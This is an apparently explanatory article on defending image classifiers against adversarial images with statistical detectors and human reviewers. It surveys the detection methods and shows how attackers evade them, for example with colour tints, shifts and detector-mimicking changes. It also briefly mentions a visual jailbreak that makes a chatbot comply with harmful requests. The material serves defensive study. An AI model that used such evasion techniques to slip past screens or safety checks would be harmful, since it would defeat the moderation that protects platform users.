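# Screening images for adversarial manipulation with statistical tests and human reviewers

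## Adversarial images and how a semiautomatic screen handles them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "robin", "nudity" or "no tumour", usually with a confidence score. An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has made or altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Adversarial attacks go back more than two decades, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses*, and the older ones targeted spam filters and fraud-detection systems. Work on images grew quickly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to see could alter the label a neural network gave a photograph. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues, lists content moderation, medical imaging, factory inspection and self-driving cars among the uses at risk.

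One defence is a semiautomatic screen, in which software gives every incoming image a suspicion score, lets most through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. This works only if the alteration leaves a trace that a statistical test or a person can detect. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep their images natural, meaning close to unaltered photographs. Naturalness can mean how an image looks to people or how it measures on a test. An image may look normal but have unusual test results, or the reverse.

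### How a small change misleads a classifier

In an example from Guo and colleagues, the neural network VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. When they shift the pixel values slightly, none by more than 4/255 of the full brightness range, the network returns a wrong category, though a person still sees the same robin. In an example from Queen Mary University of London, a hare is labeled "armadillo". The perturbation (the difference between the adversarial image and the clean one) had to be magnified up to 20 times to be visible on the page.

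*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. If an attacker moves every value by a small amount ε, each in the direction that does the most damage given its weight, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The change to the total therefore grows with the number of values, even though each value still changes by only ε.

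As an invented example, suppose a classifier's weights all have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and it labels an image "robin" whenever the weighted total is above zero. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one such photograph scores 3. Moving every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, against its weight lowers the total by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7, so the score falls to −1.7. Each value contributes about 0.00003 to that drop. Random grain of the same strength would shift the total by only about 0.012, because the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. The label changes because every value moves against its weight, and a viewer cannot see the direction of those moves.

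Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a visible change, though people can still read the digits easily. The same method made one of their deep networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers took this result as evidence that such networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness.

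### Restricted and unrestricted attacks

A restricted attack keeps the perturbation below a fixed numerical size, usually a maximum change per pixel. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all the values at once, each by at most 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the range.

Researchers use these limits largely for convenience, since they allow defences to be compared on equal terms. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers hardened against attack, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images under attack. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% under attack. Hardening also lowers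 accuracy on clean images, where the best unhardened CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%. An operator who needs high accuracy on ordinary images therefore has some reason to leave the classifier unhardened and put a screen behind it.

A numerical limit on how much an image can change is a poor guide to what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most images, is a huge change by any of the usual numerical measures. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original by such a measure, even though one looks unchanged and the other looks ruined.

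Unrestricted attacks drop the limit. They change colour, shape, texture or content, sometimes by a large amount, and aim for a result that still passes as an ordinary photograph. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found the usual descriptions loose and wrote a formal definition for attacks that start from an existing image. It begins with a picture that has one correct label, which the classifier gets right. After the alteration, three things must hold:

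- people would still give the picture that label;
- the classifier gives another;
- people's average rating of how modified the altered pictures look differs from their average rating of the originals by no more than a tolerance Δ, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 on their rating scale.

The last condition compares altered images with the collection they came from, so the quality of that collection matters. ImageNet contains old, badly lit, low-resolution pictures, and an altered image with the same defects looks natural among them. For a screen, "natural" therefore has to mean natural compared with the images it receives. On most platforms, many of these are compressed, filtered or cropped.

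This definition is hard to meet. Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks with 346 people, and none met the condition on appearance. An attacker with no numerical limit can search for changes that look natural, but may not find them.

Some unrestricted attacks don't start from an original image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously labeled as either a bird or a bicycle. The attacker won if the classifier confidently gave the wrong label. Without an original, there is no perturbation to measure, and only people can decide the right label.

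### One image through the screen

In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000,000 images a day, 100 of them adversarial. Each of the 100 is a prohibited image that somebody has altered until the platform's classifier labels it "allowed", so without a screen all 100 would appear on the site. The other 999,900 are clean, meaning nobody has altered them to mislead the classifier.

When one of the 100 pictures arrives, the classifier labels it "allowed". A detector then computes a suspicion score from the picture's own statistics, the classifier's response to it, or a comparison of a whole batch of pictures with earlier ones. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a detector that looks at the patterns of variation that contribute least to ordinary photographs and raises the score when those patterns are unusually uneven in strength. If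 the score is below a threshold, the picture goes live. If it is above the threshold, the system holds the picture until a reviewer rejects or releases it.

Platforms divide the labour this way because of volume. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) notes that users upload too much material for platforms to rely on human moderators alone. It cites YouTube, where machine-learning algorithms flag 98% of the videos that the company removes for violent extremism. That figure is for ordinary moderation, not adversarial images specifically, but the division of labour is the same.

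The choice of threshold trades safety against usefulness. *Playing it Safe* (2019), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, explains that a classifier that never declines is open to attack, while one that always declines is perfectly safe but useless. In their contest, Brown and colleagues let a classifier decline on at most 20% of a set of clean pictures. On the example platform, the same allowance would send about 200,000 clean images a day to reviewers.

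For the attacks themselves, the arithmetic takes one line:

share of attacks stopped = detection rate × share of flagged attacks the reviewer rejects

The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. Suppose it is 80% and reviewers reject 90% of the adversarial images they see (both rates are also invented). Of the day's 100 attacks, the detector flags 80, and reviewers reject 72 of those. The other 28 get through, 20 because the detector missed them and 8 because reviewers released them. Even flawless reviewers would stop only 80 attacks, because they see only the images the detector flags.

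The reviewers' rejection rate has to be measured on images that the detector flagged. If the detector mostly flags crude attacks, reviewers will do well on those, and the rate may drop when a lower threshold sends them subtler ones. The formula also leaves out clean images and failed attacks, which are altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The number of clean images in the queue depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images that the detector flags. With 999,900 clean images arriving every day, even a low rate fills most of the queue with them.

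### What a natural look does to both rates

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London distinguish two properties of an attack that correspond roughly to the two parts of the formula. Detectability is how well a defence mechanism can tell that somebody altered the image. Noticeability is how well a person can see the perturbation, which researchers can measure by showing the original alongside the image or by asking how natural the image looks by itself. An attacker who reduces both properties lowers both the detection rate and the rejection rate. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 50% and the rejection rate from 90% to 60%, the screen stops 30 attacks a day instead of 72. It would stop 45 if only the detection rate fell, and 48 if only the rejection rate fell.

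It is less clear whether an attacker can evade both the statistical test and the reviewer at once. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought that evading one makes it harder to evade the other. One of their detectors checks how the classifier spreads its confidence over the possible labels. When they required adversarial CIFAR-10 images to show a typical spread, the search for such images succeeded in only 63% to 83% of cases. The change averaged over the picture, calculated from their figures, rose from about 2 steps out of 255 to between 5 and 13. They concluded that several detectors together could force an attacker to make increasingly conspicuous changes, which would help the reviewer.

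The idea is attractive for a semiautomatic system, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers measured the size of the perturbation but did not test whether people could see it, and a busy reviewer may well miss an average of 5 steps. They also tested their own attempts at evasion, and other people have since made better ones. Gilmer and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of the published detectors. According to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), this keeps happening because an attacker who knows which features the detector uses can adjust the image until it imitates them. With enough attempts, the image can score as "more benign" than real photographs.

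Gilmer and colleagues make the same point in terms of who moves first. If attackers settle on a method and never revise it, their images form a fixed population that a defender can sample and learn to recognise. There is no such population when attackers build each image against the defender's current system. A detection rate therefore applies only to a detector facing a particular kind of attacker, and the 80% above would need a note specifying which kind.

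### When an attacker needs naturalness at all

Most research on restricted attacks assumes that the attacker must be stealthy. Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers would actually need to be, and classified them by what they start from and what requirements the finished input must meet.

| Category | Starting point | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | People cannot tell it from the original | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
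| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | The same specific content is still clear; visible changes are fine | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | A person takes it for a real input | A disguise that has to pass both cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | It carries a certain kind of content | Spam in the form of an image |
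| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

One group of researchers looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a perturbed image that nobody could distinguish from the original, and as of 2018 they had not found one. A change that is hard to spot often helps an attacker, by giving them deniability or more time before anyone reacts, but an attack seldom requires it.

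Cases differ in whether a person sees the image and what that person is trying to judge, whether the original is available for comparison, and whether the content must stay fixed. A semiautomatic screen changes the first of these, because people see images that only software would otherwise have examined. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a driver who alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. People can review the photographs, and anyone wrongly ticketed can contest the fine, so causing a misreading only guarantees human review. The driver would do better with something that defeats both cameras and people, such as simulated mud.

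**A prohibited picture on a platform.** Somebody who wants to post any objectionable picture is under a content constraint only. Somebody who wants to post an intimate picture of a particular person has to preserve that content. In both cases the audience will put up with borders, odd colours and heavy cropping, and nobody has the original to compare. *Old Tricks, New Models*, *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026)

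 audits three commercial moderation services with simple visual transformations of this kind. Naturalness matters to these attackers for one reason, which is to stay below the detector's threshold. Once a reviewer opens the picture, a natural look gives no protection, because the reviewer is judging the content and the content is plainly prohibited. On the example platform the rejection rate could stay high even for flawless alterations, and most of the losses would come from images that no reviewer ever saw.

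Whether a reviewer rejects a manipulated identity photograph depends on what the reviewer can compare it with. Suppose an applicant uploads a portrait altered so that software matches it to the photograph on a stolen passport. A reviewer with both pictures on screen sees two different faces and can reject the application without noticing any tampering. Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument about a guarded checkpoint, where an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also works on guards, to a trick that works only on the software. If the applicant is instead on a list of banned people and wants to avoid a match, the reviewer doesn't know the banned faces and sees an ordinary portrait. The only thing left to notice is the alteration, and if it looks natural, both the detection rate and the rejection rate can fall.

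**A medical scan.** Guo and colleagues warn that imperceptible changes to X-rays or CT scans could lead to misdiagnosis. This case comes closest to requiring an altered image that nobody can distinguish from the original, because the scan belongs to a particular patient, the anatomy has to stay the same, and the hospital may hold an untouched copy. But if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, an alteration that preserves the anatomy won't change the radiologist's reading, which overrides the false label, as with the misread licence plate. The attack works where nobody reads the scan or where the reader defers to the software. A reviewer who gets such a scan from the screen must be trained to diagnose from it, since someone who can only judge whether it looks like a normal scan will release it.

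## Testing one image against the statistics of natural photographs

The simplest detectors compute statistics from an image's pixels and compare them with values typical of ordinary photographs. They don't need access to the classifier, unlike tests of how it responds, so an operator can use the same detector to screen inputs to any model.

### What is regular about a photograph

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, because a stretch of sky, skin or wall covers many pixels and its brightness changes gradually. The three colour channels are related too, because more light on a surface usually raises red, green and blue together. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the dependence between neighbouring values, which an attack changes when it alters pixels.

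The same regularity appears in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Broad shading has a low frequency, and fine texture has a high one. In a typical photograph, the strength of the variation is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, whereas random noise has about the same strength at every frequency. Suppose the photograph's variation has a strength of 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a frequency a hundred times higher. Noise of strength 0.5 would then equal 0.5% of the photograph's variation at the low frequency and 50% at the high one, so a detector has the best chance of finding it in the fine detail.

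Another test removes local brightness and contrast by subtracting from each pixel the average of its surroundings, then dividing by how much those surroundings vary. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, show that the resulting values for a clean photograph form a histogram close to a bell curve, and that attacked versions of the same photograph give noticeably different histograms.

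Adversarial noise disturbs these statistics because the attacker uses the classifier's weights to choose the direction of each change, with little regard for the neighbouring pixels. Two adjacent pixels in a smooth sky may move in opposite directions. Odd colours can have a similar effect if they appear abruptly, such as when red jumps at one pixel but green and blue do not. A gradual tint over the whole picture barely changes the fine detail.

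Most published results for these tests come from a few restricted attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes the image in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) search for the smallest change that alters the label, so they are the hardest of these attacks for a pixel test to detect.

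### Weight on low-ranked principal components

Principal component analysis takes a collection of images and finds the patterns along which they vary, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. In photographs the high-ranked patterns are broad gradients of light and dark. The low-ranked ones are fine alternations from pixel to pixel that seldom occur with any strength. The detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel measures these low-ranked patterns in four steps:

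1. Centre the training images on zero, compute their covariance matrix C and factor it as C = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are the patterns, and Σ holds the variance of each.
2. For a new image x, compute Σ^(−1/2)Uᵀx. This gives one coefficient per pattern, scaled by how much that pattern usually varies.
3. Keep only the low-ranked coefficients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, and the detector keeps those from the 2,500th onward.
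4. Compute the variance of the coefficients that remain. A high variance is suspicious.

The scaling in step 2 is mostly what makes a perturbation detectable. In an invented example, the strength of each pattern in a group has a standard deviation of 0.01 across clean images. After scaling, a clean image's coefficients for these patterns have a variance of about 1. If a perturbation shifts the strength of each pattern by 0.05, up or down at random, it shifts each scaled coefficient by 5, and the variance rises to about 26.

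Hendrycks and Gimpel report their results as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. For the one-step attack, the AUC was 100% on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Tiny-ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs). For a gentler, multi-step attack, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

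Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own test by searching for adversarial images whose variance stayed within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. However, an attacker who can choose the picture needs only one from the remaining 8%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that later attacks might bypass the detector completely.

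Later papers were more critical of the test. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists it as ineffective on CIFAR-10 and possible for attackers to circumvent, and Liu and colleagues say that it works only on MNIST. MNIST makes a test of this kind look more effective because the corners of its images, unlike those of photographs, are almost always black. The patterns there have almost no variance, so the scaling divides by a number close to zero. Every one-step adversarial digit landed more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

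### Locally normalised brightness

Researchers who estimate image quality have long used natural scene statistics, which are measurements that come out much the same for most undistorted photographs. Kherchouche and colleagues use them to detect attacks. They begin by normalising each pixel:

Î = (I − μ) / (σ + C)

Here I is the pixel's value, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the 7-by-7 block around it, with more weight on pixels near the centre. C is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

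The table shows this calculation for an invented patch of nearly even sky, before and after a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses a 3-by-3 block with equal weights, ignores C, and applies the same μ and σ to the centre pixel and its neighbour.

| | Clean patch | Perturbed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 119, 120, 121 | 123, 116, 125 |
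| Middle row | 119, 121, 121 | 115, 125, 117 |
| Bottom row | 119, 120, 120 | 123, 116, 124 |
| Average μ | 120 | 120.4 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.82 | 4.06 |
| Centre pixel, normalised | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Pixel to its right, normalised | 1.22 | −0.85 |
| Product of the two | 1.50 | −0.95 |

The centre pixel's normalised value barely changes, because the perturbation raised the local spread along with the pixel. But its neighbour, which was also above the local average, is now below it, so the product of their normalised values changes from positive to negative. A real perturbation is less regular than this checkerboard, but over a whole image it still lowers many such products.

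Kherchouche and colleagues therefore measure both the values and the products. They fit the normalised values with a generalised Gaussian curve, whose height at x is proportional to exp(−(|x|/α)^β). The shape parameter β is 2 for an ordinary bell curve and lower for one with a sharper peak and longer tails, while α sets the width. This fit gives two features, shape and variance. The products of neighbouring values have a lopsided distribution, so a curve with separate left and right widths fits them better. That curve gives four features (mean, shape, left variance and right variance) in each of four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals), bringing the total to 18 per image. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, then classifies the image as clean or adversarial.

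The detector, trained on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 PGD images from each dataset, detected 100% of FGSM, PGD and C&W images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it missed only 2% of the C&W images. False-positive rates ranged from 1.9% to 2.3%.

Aldahdooh and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, retested a detector with these 18 features against a wider range of attacks and got much worse results. The table gives the share of images the detector flagged.

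| Images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.6% | 21.9% |
| FGSM, up to 16/255 per value | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| PGD, up to 16/255 per value | 93.2% | 83.7% |
| PGD, up to 8/255 per value | 57.1% | 58.2% |
| PGD, small cap on the summed change | 11.4% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| Average over all attacks with full access to the classifier | 47.9% | 44.8% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the detector flagged PGD images with a small summed change slightly less often than it flagged clean images. The same kind of attack was still effective on CIFAR-10, where it cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 5.3%.

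Some of the gap between the two studies comes from the strength of the attacks. Kherchouche and colleagues set C&W to produce high confidence in the wrong label, which usually takes a larger perturbation. The retest included a version without that setting, and the detector caught 27.5% of those images on CIFAR-10. The retest also trained the detector on PGD images at six strengths, several of them far above 8/255, which may have tuned it to coarser noise. Aldahdooh and colleagues think that training on more kinds of attack would help. Even so, PGD at about 8/255 gave 100% detection on CIFAR-10 in one study and 57% in the other, so an operator can't attribute either figure to the 18 features alone.

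### Residuals from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in a picture by making tiny changes to its pixels, and steganalysis is the detection of such changes. Adversarial attacks are similar enough that Goodfellow and colleagues called them a kind of accidental steganography. Liu and colleagues borrowed two sets of steganalysis features to detect adversarial images. Both sets measure the residual left after the picture's content is removed, which is the part of each pixel's value that can't be predicted from its neighbours.

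The simplest prediction is that a pixel equals the one beside it, which gives the residual

z(i, j) = X(i, j+1) − X(i, j)

The residuals in the middle row of the sky patch are 2 and 0 before the perturbation and 10 and −8 after it. A smooth area should give small residuals, but after the perturbation they are large and alternate in sign.

The smaller feature set, called SPAM, estimates the probability of each such difference given the two before it. It ignores differences outside the range −3 to 3, which leaves seven possible values and 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations of three successive differences. SPAM computes these probabilities in eight directions, then averages the horizontal and vertical ones into one set and the diagonal ones into another, for a total of 686 features.

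The larger set, the spatial rich model, uses 45 ways of predicting a pixel from its neighbours. Some take the smallest or largest of several residuals, so they respond to edges in more than one direction. The model rounds and caps the residuals, then counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs. This produces 34,671 features, which go to a group of simple linear classifiers.

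Liu and colleagues also give more weight to the pixels that an attacker is most likely to change. They pick several wrong labels at random, compute how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's score for each label, and average the results into a map. This step needs access to the classifier, so the detector no longer works from the image alone.

They report accurate detection, but they assume the defender knows which attack produced the image. For real use, they suggest running a series of detectors, each trained on one common attack. False alarms would then add up, so five detectors that each flag a different 2% of clean images would together flag 10%.

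They also argue that an attacker can't directly use the usual method of attacking the detector and the classifier together, because the detector isn't a neural network. Its counting and rounding steps do remove the smooth gradient that most attacks follow. But Kherchouche and colleagues describe a technique that replaces such steps with a smooth approximation, which they note breaks most defences that rely on preprocessing the image. The lack of a gradient will therefore probably slow an informed attacker rather than stop them.

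### The Fourier spectrum

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. For a colour channel X of N by N pixels, the coefficient for the wave numbered (l, k) is

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixels (m, n). Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude, √(Re² + Im²), gives the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the wave's position.

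For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 100, 101, 102 and 103. The lowest-frequency coefficient is their sum, 406. The highest-frequency coefficient is their alternating sum, 100 − 101 + 102 − 103 = −2. If an attacker adds 4, −4, 4 and −4 to the pixel values, the lowest-frequency coefficient remains 406, but the magnitude of the highest-frequency coefficient rises from 2 to 14.

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) built a detector from these magnitudes in *SpectralDefense*. They reasoned that the changes look random in the pixels, where their position depends on the picture, but are systematic in the spectrum. They attacked CIFAR-10 images that the network VGG-16 had labelled correctly and kept about 8,000 pairs of original and attacked images in which the attack succeeded. For each attack they trained a separate logistic regression, a classifier that weighs all 3,072 magnitudes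 and returns a probability.

With changes of up to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 8/255, the AUC was 99.7% for FGSM, 97.8% for BIM and 97.9% for PGD, but only 60.9% for DeepFool and 56.1% for C&W. The detector flagged 51% of the C&W images and, calculating from the reported precision, about 42% of the clean ones, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a flag. Even for PGD, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 6%. The phase of the images was no use for telling clean from attacked ones, though the phase of the network's internal responses did help with DeepFool and C&W.

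Other work from 2021 shows the same split. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) finds that magnitudes alone are enough to detect AutoAttack, a standard set of strong restricted attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) applies the same simple detector to the perturbations in the RobustBench leaderboard to judge how strong they are. In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Khakhi and colleagues (2021) combined magnitude and phase with the image's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its values are. Accuracy was 99% for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, but 50% for DeepFool and C&W on the larger photographs of ImageNet, which is no better than guessing when half the images are clean.

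A defender needs to check more than an image's highest frequencies. Harder and colleagues cite earlier research that found adversarial changes at lower frequencies too, and their own detector uses the whole spectrum.

### Combined features in FeatureLens

By December 2025 researchers were combining several of these measurements in one small detector. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, compute 51 features from each image:

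- nine describe the frequency spectrum, including the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies and the spectrum's entropy;
- 39 describe gradients, meaning how steeply brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction, with 36 of them forming a histogram of directions;
- one gives the density of edges, and one the average response to a set of texture filters;
- the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

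A small classifier makes the decision from these numbers. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a two-layer neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The models have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, compared with around a million for a typical deep detector. In XGBoost, the most influential features included the share of energy at middle frequencies, the spectrum's entropy and one direction of the gradient histogram. Cutting the set to 37 features reduced performance by about 5%.

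The tests used images from the FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks and from DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial images made from ImageNet. The set for each attack had 6,000 images, half of them clean. When training and test images came from the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%. When the test attack was new to the detector, accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%, and XGBoost averaged 95.22%. Two comparison detectors that rely on the classifier's responses averaged no more than about 86% on new attacks.

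All three FeatureLens classifiers reached at least 98.4% on C&W when trained on that attack, far above the 54.7% that the Fourier detector of Harder and colleagues reached in 2021. The two studies used different images and attack settings, so the richer features may not explain the whole improvement.

The drop in accuracy on new attacks may be partly due to the threshold. XGBoost's average AUC on them was 99.42%, well above its accuracy. The detector still ranked nearly all adversarial images above clean ones, but a threshold learned from one attack did not suit another. An operator could instead set the threshold from clean images, which requires no guess about the attack. Those images would have to come from the operator's own traffic, because a threshold that suits ImageNet photographs may not suit memes.

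Yang and colleagues also offer two theorems to support the claim that clean and adversarial images are separable, but neither shows that a detector can separate them in general. In the first, they prove that the distance between an image's features before and after an attack is at least as large as the shift in two of those features. This is true of any distance, even when both shifts are zero, so it does not show that an attack changes the features. In the second, they construct a dividing line for a single pair of images, one clean and one attacked. A detector needs one line that works for all images, and only the experiments provide evidence on whether such a line exists.

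The experiments also have gaps. Yang and colleagues say they kept DAmageNet out of training, but their results include detectors trained on it, so only some of the runs show performance on DAmageNet as an unknown attack. They tested no colour attack. Their "unrestricted attack" is a visual jailbreak, a picture with added noise that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy on this attack rose from 86.82% when the noise was at most 16/255 to 98.20% when it had no limit, because removing the limit made the noise stronger and easier to detect. This does not test an attacker who uses the same freedom to make the picture look natural.

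### Clean images that look unnatural to a test

All of these detectors measure how unusual an image is, but many images are unusual without having been manipulated. In the retest by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the detector based on natural scene statistics flagged no clean MNIST digits and 0.5% of clean house-number photographs, but 6.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and about 22% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images. They attribute the last figure to noisy pictures in the dataset. Noise from a dim room or a cheap sensor disturbs neighbouring pixels much as an attack does. But noisy pictures can't be the whole explanation, since Kherchouche and colleagues reported a rate of only 2.3% on the same dataset, and how the detector was trained also matters.

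Noisy photographs are only one kind of unusual image that a real platform receives. The formulas suggest how several other kinds should behave, but each platform would have to measure the size of the effect on its own uploads.

**Screenshots** contain large areas of exactly one colour, where every residual and normalised value is zero. Text adds abrupt jumps. In a 3-by-3 block with eight white pixels and a black one at the centre, the centre's normalised value is −2.83, the most extreme possible in an equally weighted block of nine. The histogram therefore has a tall spike at zero and long tails, quite unlike a bell curve.

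Heavy JPEG compression, by contrast, reduces high-frequency energy across most of the image, because it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards much of the fine detail in each. It also creates small jumps in pixel values where the blocks meet. A detector that flags only excess fine detail may let such an image pass, but one that has learned both upper and lower limits for normal photographs may flag it.

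Filters vary in how much they affect the four tests. Smoothing a face removes fine detail, sharpening exaggerates it, and a film-grain effect adds noise. Changes to brightness or warmth have little effect on any of the tests, for the same reason that colour attacks are hard to catch.

AI-generated pictures can have unusual spectra because the software builds them up from coarse to fine. Harder and colleagues point out that other researchers had already used the Fourier spectrum to detect deepfakes. This is a problem for a screen because a synthetic picture is still clean if nobody made it to mislead the classifier. A reviewer who receives such a picture because of its spectrum may correctly see that it is artificial and still have no evidence of an attack.

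One way to reduce false alarms, which take up reviewers' time, is to train the detector on the images that cause them and label those images clean. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest this for noisy pictures. But a detector trained to accept grain will also accept perturbations that resemble grain. An operator who adds noisy photographs to the training set should measure the detection rate again on weak attacks, where it is likely to fall most.

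### Changes the tests should miss

Smooth colour changes are the clearest gap. Suppose an attacker alters one colour channel by multiplying every value by a and adding b, which makes the picture warmer, cooler or more contrasty. Over the small block around each pixel, the average becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The normalised value is then

(aI + b − aμ − b) / (aσ + C) = (I − μ) / (σ + C/a)

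When C is tiny, this is almost exactly the value before the change. Adding 20 to every pixel in the sky patch would leave all its normalised values unchanged, even though the shift is five times the size of the perturbation in the table.

The other three tests do little better. In the Fourier spectrum, b changes only the coefficient for the overall average, and a multiplies all the others equally. Setting b to 20 raises the sum of the row of four pixels from 406 to 486 but leaves its highest-frequency magnitude at 2. In the steganalysis features, b cancels out of every difference, and a value of a close to 1 changes small differences only slightly. Setting a to 1.1 raises the variance of low-ranked principal components by about 21%, whereas the noise in the example above raised it to 26 times the original. A tint that varies gradually across the picture has nearly the same effect, because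 a and b are almost constant within any small block.

Adjusting an image's colours leaves some marks. Rounding the new pixel values to whole numbers can open gaps in the range of values, and bright areas can pile up at 255. A steganalysis detector might detect either, but ordinary colour adjustments leave the same marks, so a detector that flagged them would flag a large share of ordinary uploads. These marks therefore don't distinguish an innocent edit from one made by an attacker who searched plausible tints for one that changes the label.

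An attacker can also preserve an image's local statistics by shifting or rotating it. A shift that wraps around the edges leaves every Fourier magnitude unchanged. In the retest by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the natural-scene detector caught only 12% of adversarial MNIST digits made by shifting and rotating, although it did well against the same attack on images of house numbers.

Detection results are mixed when an attack changes only a few pixels. The measurements are averaged over the whole image, so a small altered area can have little effect on them. Against an attack that alters as few pixels as possible, the same detector caught 90% of altered images on house numbers, 47% on CIFAR-10, 17% on Tiny-ImageNet and almost none on MNIST. The Tiny-ImageNet figure is lower than the share of clean images the detector flagged.

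Pixel tests cannot detect some attacks. A photograph of a licence plate under simulated mud, or of a disguised face at a checkpoint, has the usual statistical regularities of natural photographs. So does an unaltered photograph that someone chose because the classifier gets it wrong.

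## Testing one image by how the classifier responds to it

An adversarial image can have ordinary pixel statistics, but it still has to make the classifier produce the wrong label. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features, until the last layer turns the final features into a probability for each label. If an attacker tints a photograph of a robin until the classifier labels it "frog", the final features must have moved towards those of frogs, even if the tint looks natural.

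This movement may leave detectable signs. Blurring the picture slightly may remove the wrong label. The features may be unusual for a frog, or the early layers may still match a robin while the later ones match a frog. Researchers have built tests for each of these signs, but an attack doesn't have to produce any of them. If the robin's features end up among those of real frogs, the tests have little to detect.

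### Comparing predictions before and after a mild change

Blurring a photograph of a robin leaves the robin recognizable but can destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. Xu, Evans and Qi (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017) therefore run the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, and flag the image if the predictions differ too much.

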